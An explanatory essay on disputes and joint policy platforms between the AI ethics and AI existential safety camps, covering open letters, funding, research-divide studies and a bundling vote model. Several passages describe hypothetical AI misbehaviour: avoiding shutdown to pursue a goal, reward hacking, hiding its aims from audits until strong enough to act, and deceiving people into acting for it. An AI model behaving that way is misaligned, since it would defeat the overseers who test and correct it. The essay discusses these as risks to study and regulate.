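# Joint policy platforms of the AI ethics and AI existential safety camps: disputes, legislation and tradeoffs

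## The two camps and what a joint platform is

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence disagree about which harms the rules should deal with first. The AI ethics camp starts from present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already in use do to identifiable people, such as a hiring program that marks women down or a sexual deepfake of a classmate. The AI safety camp starts from catastrophic risk, the chance that more capable systems will cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. The most extreme form of this is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The camps have quarrelled in public for years, most loudly since 2023, but they have also signed the same declarations and backed some of the same bills.

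The labels "ethics" and "safety" remain in use, though both camps have grounds to dislike them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that using "safety" to refer only to extinction makes discrimination by police software seem not to be a safety matter for the people it harms. "Ethics" is also misleading, because concern for future generations is an ethical position too.

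### Origins, remedies and money

The fear behind AI safety predates computers. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, and Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might take control (Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). The modern camp grew out of work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom after 2000. They argued that a very intelligent system could have any final goal, even a silly one, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. A system told only to make paperclips might therefore remove the humans who stand in its way, without malice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and supervising systems too complex for people to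 check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available, gave the field many of its people and much of its sense of what to prioritise.

AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers see a badly specified objective where ethics researchers see a social system that builds existing inequalities into software, and ask whose objective it was. Ethics researchers therefore propose audits, design with the participation of affected people, and a way to contest automated decisions. Safety researchers work on interpreting a model's internal workings, monitoring its reasoning, and testing it for dangerous abilities before release. The ethics camp has two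 main academic conferences, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both running since 2018. The safety camp has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and publishes much of its work as preprints and blog posts.

Bristow and colleagues think the dispute between the camps may stem from a factual disagreement over the likelihood of an AI that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers mostly treat the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. People who consider the chance negligible will naturally see money spent on guarding against it as wasted, which is the core of the distraction argument.

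The sums are large and uneven. The biggest safety funder by far, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Nearer the ethics side, ten foundations including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network have pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, which must also cover the arts, education and labour. The comparison is rough because neither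 figure covers everything a camp receives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cautions against attributing the divide to financial interest alone.

The two camps ask lawmakers to act on different kinds of evidence. The safety camp's most far-reaching demand is a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Lawmakers would have to impose the ban before anyone had come to harm, based on expert judgement about systems that do not yet exist. A typical demand from the ethics camp is legal restriction of non-consensual deepfakes, which already have victims who can testify. Even so, Bristow and colleagues list an open letter for deepfake restrictions among their examples of work that people from both camps can join.

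### Where the division is too neat

Kasirzadeh disputes the division between the two camps. The usual picture of existential risk, which she calls decisive, is that one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, ends human prospects. She proposes an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems that depend on one another. Some of the damage is self-reinforcing, as when a government extends surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Societies gradually lose the capacity to correct themselves, until a shock they would once have absorbed causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

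She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hijack, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot coordinate. Regional wars follow. The ethics camp already works on nearly every element of this scenario.

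If Kasirzadeh is right, rules against disinformation and mass surveillance also protect against existential risk, and a government would need both central control over the most advanced systems and a network of sector regulators who share data on how smaller harms compound. Her argument is weakest where it claims that a collapse would be "unrecoverable". She acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example shows that shocks spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since it largely recovered from that one. She also doesn't estimate how probable the scenario is. Kasirzadeh grants that not every social harm has existential implications, and a person wrongly refused a loan has a legitimate complaint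 even if the refusal doesn't contribute to a collapse.

Researchers are harder to sort into the two camps than ideas are. Roytburg and Miller classified researchers by the vocabulary of their papers and found that 51% of the 4,564 with at least two papers in the collection used terms from both fields.

Many of the organisations that now press for AI rules belong to neither camp. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles, include the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, an association of audiobook narrators, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Institute for Family Studies. They mostly complain of present harms, which puts them closer to the ethics camp. But they did not come out of its research tradition, and some of the religious conservatives among them would agree with its scholars on little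 else. They bring members and voters, which researchers in both camps mostly lack.

### Joint platforms and bundling

A joint platform is a declaration, coalition programme or bill that sets out demands on behalf of both camps. Bundling means putting demands about different harms into one text, campaign or law, so that they succeed or fail together. The camps cooperate in four ways, which involve different degrees of bundling.

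The loosest form of joint platform is a shared statement. A recent example is the Pro-Human declaration, whose main sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, is a safety-side think tank founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the participants wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. It combines a ban on superintelligence with child protection, rights over personal data and a broad sharing of AI's economic benefits. The endorsers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk, along with Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. They can support the same conclusions for different reasons, which political theorists call an incompletely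 theorized agreement. Yet none of the 33 principles names bias or discrimination, the ethics camp's oldest subject, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence that a text covers both agendas evenly. Combining the agendas has few drawbacks at this stage, because no legislature votes on the result. An organisation can also sign while stating its doubts, as the Project Liberty Institute did when it remarked that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration.

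In the second form, a broad coalition pools its influence behind a narrow bill that deals with one kind of harm. SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), drew support from well outside the safety camp. A union that lobbies for such a bill gets little for its own members and has to hope that its allies will help it later.

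A single law that covers both kinds of risk ties the two camps' demands together most tightly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has rules against present harms, such as discriminatory uses of AI, and separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Because lawmakers vote on the whole package, a demand that would have lost on its own can pass, but negotiators can also weaken one part to win agreement on another.

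Finally, the camps can promote separate bills with overlapping supporters, such as one on chatbots for children and another on frontier models. If one bill is defeated, the other can still pass. But a legislature can also pass whichever is politically easier and let the other fail in committee.

### Two measurements of the research divide

The camps' ability to build joint platforms depends partly on whether their members interact at all. Two studies have tried to measure this interaction among researchers.

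Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant hits, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within a camp.

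The study also gives a figure for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, both lower than the overall 83.1%. The three figures fit together exactly if every collaboration counted joins two people labelled either safety or ethics, because a collaboration between the camps then counts once in the overall total but lowers both camps' own figures. The study must have left the mixed half of the authors out of the calculation or assigned them to a camp. So the 83.1% describes how separate the two camps are, and is weak evidence about the many people in between.

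The study's other headline finding is weaker. Its summary attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results show that the best-connected 5% of authors, not papers, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections, and the split between the camps adds very little to that here. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Even this result is odd, because the share is lower still, at 15.0%, for pairs within the ethics camp.

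*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzes the content of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 3 and above count as high, which gives four modes based on whether each score is high or low.

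| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Confrontational papers try to discredit the other side. Coexistence papers present both sides' concerns without connecting them. Bridging papers state the disagreements openly and still look for problems the two sides can work on together. Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of those whose full text was available.

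Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but their scoring cannot detect refusal. It counts a paper on how a model handles noisy data as disengaged because the dispute is irrelevant to it, and does the same for a paper that cites the other field in passing. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Much of the 95.4% classed as disengaged probably reflects ordinary specialisation. The smaller groups are more informative. Open hostility is rare, though ethics papers are over four times as likely to show it as safety papers. Bridging papers most often concern whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

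The sorting is somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures do not come from an independent check.

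Neither study's data include testimony, lobbying records or votes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and lobbying, which they left out, may be the main causes of confrontation. Unions and parents' groups hardly appear in conference proceedings. Researchers who have never cited the other camp can still sign its letters, and co-authors can testify on opposite sides of a bill. Coexistence may even help in a legislature, though it looks like a failure of scholarship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that it could let groups with different beliefs form a broad coalition and face regulators together without resolving their deeper dispute.

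## What each camp has said against the other

Most of the public quarrel dates from the spring of 2023, when safety advocates published two open letters within ten weeks. ChatGPT was a few months old, and both letters drew heavy press coverage. The ethics camp's replies contain most of the arguments it still uses.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture (Kahn, 2023).

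The letter's demands came close to a joint platform. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, a system of audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. They asked readers four questions. Two were about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and losing control of civilisation.

Much of the trouble came from a footnote. To support the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, the institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper is one of the ethics camp's best-known works, and its title describes language models as programs that string likely words together without understanding them. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks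 a backlash*, Gebru complained that the institute was citing the paper for the opposite of its argument. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that a citation implied agreement with one sentence, not with the whole letter. This doesn't answer her objection, because that sentence assumes the intelligence that Gebru and her co-authors deny.

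The four then accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" in a joint reply quoted by BusinessWorld. They wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and that accountability lies with the people who build AI systems. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the institute had also cited, is harder to place in either camp. Her research was about existential threats, but she had argued that AI already in use could worsen them by influencing decisions on climate change and nuclear war. She objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the letter, saying it is sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

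These critics attacked the letter's premise, backers and priorities. None of their quoted objections concerned its demands for audits, liability or watermarks, so agreement on specific policies was not enough to win their support.

### The extinction statement

The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories when the statement came out on 30 May. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning.

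The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and to show how many shared them. They asked for no particular policy, which helped them attract people who agreed on little else. The signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that existential risk can build up from ordinary social harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks named misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment as immediate risks that governments should tackle as well. But the sentence mentions none of these risks, and critics responded to it and to the company heads who signed it. Meredith Whittaker called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

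### The distraction argument

The distraction argument holds that legislators, journalists and donors have limited time and money, so whatever they spend on a possible future catastrophe can't go to people whom AI already harms. Its most prominent platform was a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial described "fearmongering narratives" as unconstructive and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand. It added that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating the industry.

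The philosopher Huw Price replied the following year in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He relies on the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the actual figure at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's record of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk for a danger to the whole species. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to ignore the danger, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it.

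Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an event without precedent. He replies that decision-makers often have to work with contested expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough imagined disaster would justify any precaution. If expected deaths were the only measure, for example, a chance of about one in 114 billion of losing eight billion people would justify as much precaution as a one-in-100 chance of losing seven astronauts. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far higher than that.

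Price's rule is a strong reply to a headline telling people to stop talking. It is less useful against the milder complaint that existential risk gets too much attention, because a risk can be worth taking seriously without deserving most of the attention. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk.

In 2025, Müller and Spielkamp made a more careful version of the distraction argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how some safety advocates use expected-value reasoning to rank them. This method multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future, count the loss of enormous numbers of future people, so in their calculation even a 1% chance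 of extinction outweighs every present harm. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, and that a larger benefit elsewhere cannot cancel out a violation of human rights. They also think the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes over slower ones, such as a loss of rights that erodes democracy until governments can no longer cooperate in an emergency.

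Part of this criticism no longer applies to everyone in the safety camp. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, used to argue from future generations, but in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) he prefers the simpler argument that everyone alive could be killed within years. The imbalance remains even without counting future people, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would still outweigh most other items in a budget. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can defend the 1% and whether rights should enter the calculation at all.

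Häggström also questions the argument's premise that attention to the social effects of AI is fixed, so that more for safety means less for ethics. Alarm about extinction might increase the total, and some of the increase might go to the ethics camp. Early studies, including one experiment, point towards this, though he does not consider them conclusive. Whether the camps compete probably depends on the resource. Donors who care only about extinction might not have given to research on bias anyway, but a legislative committee that spends its session on one bill has less time for another.

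### Whose interests the talk serves

Critics also suspect that warnings of extinction work as advertising. According to Bristow and colleagues, such warnings can make a company's product sound powerful, attract talented people and make investors fear missing out. The company can also call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, wages and surveillance today. Müller and Spielkamp add that a warning about superintelligence doesn't threaten any current business model, because profits are safe if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

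The strongest form of this charge is that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. According to Bristow and colleagues, some in the ethics camp would settle for an admission of this. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that promoters and alarmists both help to prop up a picture of AI "with supreme capabilities".

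The companies' lobbying complicates the charge that extinction talk was a scheme to obtain convenient rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a writer who identifies with the safety camp, cites a report that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules on advanced AI. This doesn't disprove the charge, since an executive may welcome a vague call to make extinction risk a global priority and still oppose a binding test. But it makes it hard to treat the safety camp as an arm of the industry.

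Companies have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged policymakers to focus on current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content, rather than "speculative future risks". The writer in Transformer suspects that Meta was stoking the conflict between advocates of regulation, and counts thirty Meta lobbyists working on AI.

*AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) likewise concludes that the feud mainly helps large technology companies. While the camps attack each other, lobbyists tell Congress that any regulation would slow innovation and hand the lead to China. Arnold and Toner point out that a manifesto popular with Silicon Valley investors lists both existential risk and tech ethics under the heading "The Enemy". Neither they nor the writer in Transformer can show that the quarrel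 defeated a particular bill, and the two camps would still have faced far better-funded opponents if they had worked together. Their case is more persuasive as advice about where to direct effort than as an explanation of why Congress passed so little.

### TESCREAL and the right to define safety

A more personal criticism concerns the origins of the safety camp's ideas. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members and a belief that technology could transform humanity, for example by merging people with machines. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the two trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most mental tasks, to the Anglo-American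 eugenics movement. They argue that racist and ableist attitudes persist among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can safely build a system whose applications are undefined, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

The history has some basis. Crary (2026) recounts in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined "existential risk" in 2002. He used the term for threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman, a broader and stranger idea than extinction. In 2003 he argued that settling space would be so valuable that reducing risks to it should be the top moral priority.

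Häggström calls much of the critique "grievance archaeology". He objects in particular to how Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton, who had said that the replacement of humans by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out his last 14 words, in which he added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold the ideology. They recommend separating the general idea of AI safety from one objectionable version of it, in which AGI is humanity's destiny. This seems right, because we can learn little about whether a machine is dangerous from where the worry about it originated.

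The critique is more useful as a prediction about how allies will behave. Torres expects safety advocates to rejoin the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström finds this less absurd than he once did, because the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and then kept racing. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures by the institute's count, partly answers this concern, because its signatories would not lift their proposed ban for a technical solution alone. But they don't rule out superintelligence permanently, so the statement would do little to reassure someone who, like Torres, regards the whole project as colonial.

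A dispute about who gets to decide what counts as safe underlies the genealogy. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers see the safety camp as a largely white, male and highly educated group that presents its own priorities as humanity's. Bender wrote in July 2023 that such people are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Müller and Spielkamp point to the safety camp's access in Washington. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement is evidence of access, but it doesn't show what effect the fellow had.

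Some in the ethics camp also feel they were the ones ignored. Bristow and colleagues report that companies penalised employees who raised concerns about algorithmic harm, and that some of these companies now spend heavily on existential risk. Price's story of engineers whose managers overrule them fits these employees at least as well as it fits safety researchers.

### The safety camp's complaints

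Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected them from both sides. The safety researchers he talks to almost never resent work on bias or privacy, and are frustrated mainly by the insistence that their own work is harmful. His evidence is his reading of the literature and his own conversations, and he states where his sympathies lie. The difference may also reflect resources, since a well-funded group has less need to ask others to make room. Safety advocates can also be dismissive without asking for silence. Bristow and colleagues found some who described the ethics camp's concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status.

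One substantive complaint is that remedies for present harms would not prevent a catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues describe the worry as one about rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. A bias audit examines how a system treats different groups of people today. It is not meant to detect a system that behaves well under examination because it has learned to conceal its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, which is what safety researchers worry about. The complaint is weaker against measures that change a developer's incentives. Liability, for instance, gives a company a reason to avoid both kinds of harm, although nobody could enforce it after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

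Another complaint is that critics underrate what AI can do. Häggström makes the case for existential risk in three steps: a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take control is possible, it could arrive fairly soon, and without great care its goals would differ from ours. For the first step, he argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible brain. The second is less certain, but he notes that forecasts of decades in 2020 had often shortened to less than ten years by 2024. He rejects the idea that a chatbot is safe because it has no body, since a system that can persuade and deceive could get people to act for it. He complains that ethicists seldom say which step they think fails.

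Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the first step, at least for current methods. She argues that language models only manipulate the form of language, and that people imagine a mind behind fluent text, as users did with the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. In her view, claims about "reasoning" are extrapolations from performance on a limited set of tests. Her argument is a good reason not to infer understanding from conversation. It is weaker evidence that a system is harmless, because a program that finds a flaw in a bank's software can cause damage whether or not it understands anything.

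Häggström also offers some explicitly labelled speculation about why ethicists resist his arguments. One suggestion is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. Like the TESCREAL critique, this has the fault of explaining a belief by the ideology of those who hold it.

Both camps can be criticised for making recommendations too vague to carry out. In 2023, critics made this charge mainly against the pause letter. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and belongs to neither camp, saw "no literal proposals" in the moratorium. The ethics camp's demand for audits has a similar problem. Arnold and Toner describe the existing measures of AI risk as unstandardised and easy to manipulate, so a law requiring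 an audit has to specify what the auditor should measure, and researchers often don't yet know what that should be.

### Whether positions have moved

AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, but the best-known critics have not changed their minds about what the technology is. Bender's 2026 article describes AI as a "parlor trick" and an ideology, and endorses the TESCREAL analysis. In a 2025 book, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna called it a "con". The AI Now Institute has changed its strategy more than its diagnosis of the problem. In its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Amba Kak says that government policy will not bring about change unless people build power from below, and that campaigners should present AI as an issue affecting "people's material lives".

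Safety advocates have hardened their demands. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023 and an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the pause inadequate, and wrote in *Time* the week it was proposed that "we need to shut it all down". He and Nate Soares made the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People have shifted more in what they will sign. Whittaker, who had called existential risk a ghost story, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration in 2026, including its superintelligence ban. She may still not believe in the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy gives up nothing by agreeing to prohibit it, and may value the declaration's demands on data and concentrated power.

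### Facts, values and power

Her case shows how a joint platform can set aside a disagreement about facts. Many measures are worthwhile whatever the chance of an uncontrollable AI. Arnold and Toner list several, including better-staffed public agencies, independent audits, a public register of AI incidents, and clear liability. The disagreement matters again when a coalition has to choose which demand to use its limited influence on, because only one side thinks the catastrophe is likely.

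The camps can also disagree because their values differ. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety camp as broadly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and the ethics camp as more concerned with whoever bears the heaviest burdens now. Both camps can support a bill that helps everyone, but they are likely to disagree when a legislator offers strong rules on frontier models in exchange for weaker protection against discrimination. A utilitarian may think this is a good bargain, while someone who regards protection from discrimination as a right will not think it can be traded.

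Disputes about power are much harder to postpone, because the people who choose a joint platform's first sentence, pay for the campaign and speak to the press have power before anyone votes on the platform. The pause letter's proposals included audits and liability, which the ethics camp could have supported, but ethics researchers first saw the letter when it was already finished, with their work used to support a claim they rejected.

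## How joint platforms are written and how they gain or lose support

Two years before the pause letter, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed a way for the camps to work together without settling their argument. Its method, the incompletely theorized agreement, comes from constitutional law. It suits disputes in which the participants share an urgent practical problem but can't expect to resolve their underlying disagreement soon, because they lack the evidence or the time to argue it out. The participants look for a measure that each side can support for its own reasons, and leave those reasons out of the agreement. Stix and Maas count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the method's achievements.

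They suggest several subjects on which the camps could support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, including military AI, disinformation, norms for publishing research that others might misuse, and software that manipulates people's behaviour. An ethics researcher may ask legislators to restrict manipulative software because companies and governments already use it on people who never agreed to it. A safety researcher may ask for the same restriction for fear that a future government will use the software to make its values permanent.

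Stix and Maas cite three episodes from other technologies as evidence. Nanotechnology researchers split in public in the early 2000s, most visibly in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists jointly opposed defences against ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and won over key officials, which helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

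Three selected examples can't show that unity brings influence, since a field may also quarrel because it is already losing. The biologists belonged to one profession, and the missile-defence critics had one aim. None of these cases involved two groups with different aims writing both aims into a single text, as a joint platform requires.

Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements are brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when an ally will leave. An early agreement on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. Their most serious warning is about vagueness. A government can adopt a certification scheme with named safety tests, but it can't act on the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". If a joint text contains only such principles, the groups have stopped arguing openly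 about their differences without getting a policy in return.

### A model of a package vote

Joint demands eventually have to win votes, and bundling them can help or hurt their chances. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 legislators vote and a bill needs 51 votes. Thirty want rules on both present harms and catastrophic risk, 15 want only the rules on present harms, 15 want only the rules on catastrophic risk, and 40 want neither.

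| Proposal | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bill on present harms alone | 30 + 15 = 45 | fails |
| Bill on catastrophic risk alone | 30 + 15 = 45 | fails |
| Package, if single-issue backers tolerate the other half | 30 + 15 + 15 = 60 | passes |
| Package, if 10 in each group of 15 reject it | 30 + 5 + 5 = 40 | fails |
| Package, after a carve-out satisfies one group of 15 | 30 + 15 = 45 | fails |

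The package can lose up to nine of its 30 single-issue supporters and still succeed, so the outcome depends on how much those supporters dislike the half they didn't ask for. Its drafters can reduce that dislike by leaving out whatever an ally finds hardest to accept, but each omission removes something another ally demanded.

A carve-out works differently, because it gives some supporters what they want outside the package. Suppose opponents offer a separate law on child safety that satisfies the 15 legislators who cared only about present harms. Those 15 no longer need the package, so it falls back to 45 votes and fails, and the opponents have conceded only one of its demands.

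Bundling makes sense only when the separate bills would fail. Suppose that in a 100-member legislature, 40 members want both kinds of rules, 30 want neither, and two groups of 15 each want only one kind. Each bill would pass alone with 55 votes, but a package that lost 10 members from each single-issue group would get 50 and fail. The model leaves out lobbying, committee chairs and how strongly each member feels. It also leaves out opponents who would let a small bill pass but fight a large one.

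### The New Orleans meeting

Endorsers of a declaration also have to decide whether they can tolerate the parts they didn't ask for, although they don't vote on it in this way. The most ambitious attempt at a joint platform so far is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, The Verge's reporter Nguyen (2026) describes the closed meeting behind it, at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. About 90 political, religious and community leaders attended, and none of them knew who else would be there until they walked in. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's documents give 26 to 28 January. Max Tegmark had invited the participants she interviewed, including one he had also invited to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

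The institute deliberately excluded the AI industry. It had invited technology leaders to an earlier conference at Asilomar in 2017, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the 23 principles that resulted. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran corporations racing one another to artificial general intelligence. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, had noticed that companies' interests dominated any meeting they joined, because of the companies' size and money. Excluding them probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that no participant had to choose between the coalition and a company's offer, the choice that breaks up the package in the model.

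The institute involved its allies in drafting *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whereas ethics researchers had seen the pause letter only when it was finished. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the text although she couldn't attend the New Orleans meeting. The institute still wrote the preamble itself, according to the meeting's web version of the declaration. That version's roster lists about a hundred people, roughly a dozen of them institute staff.

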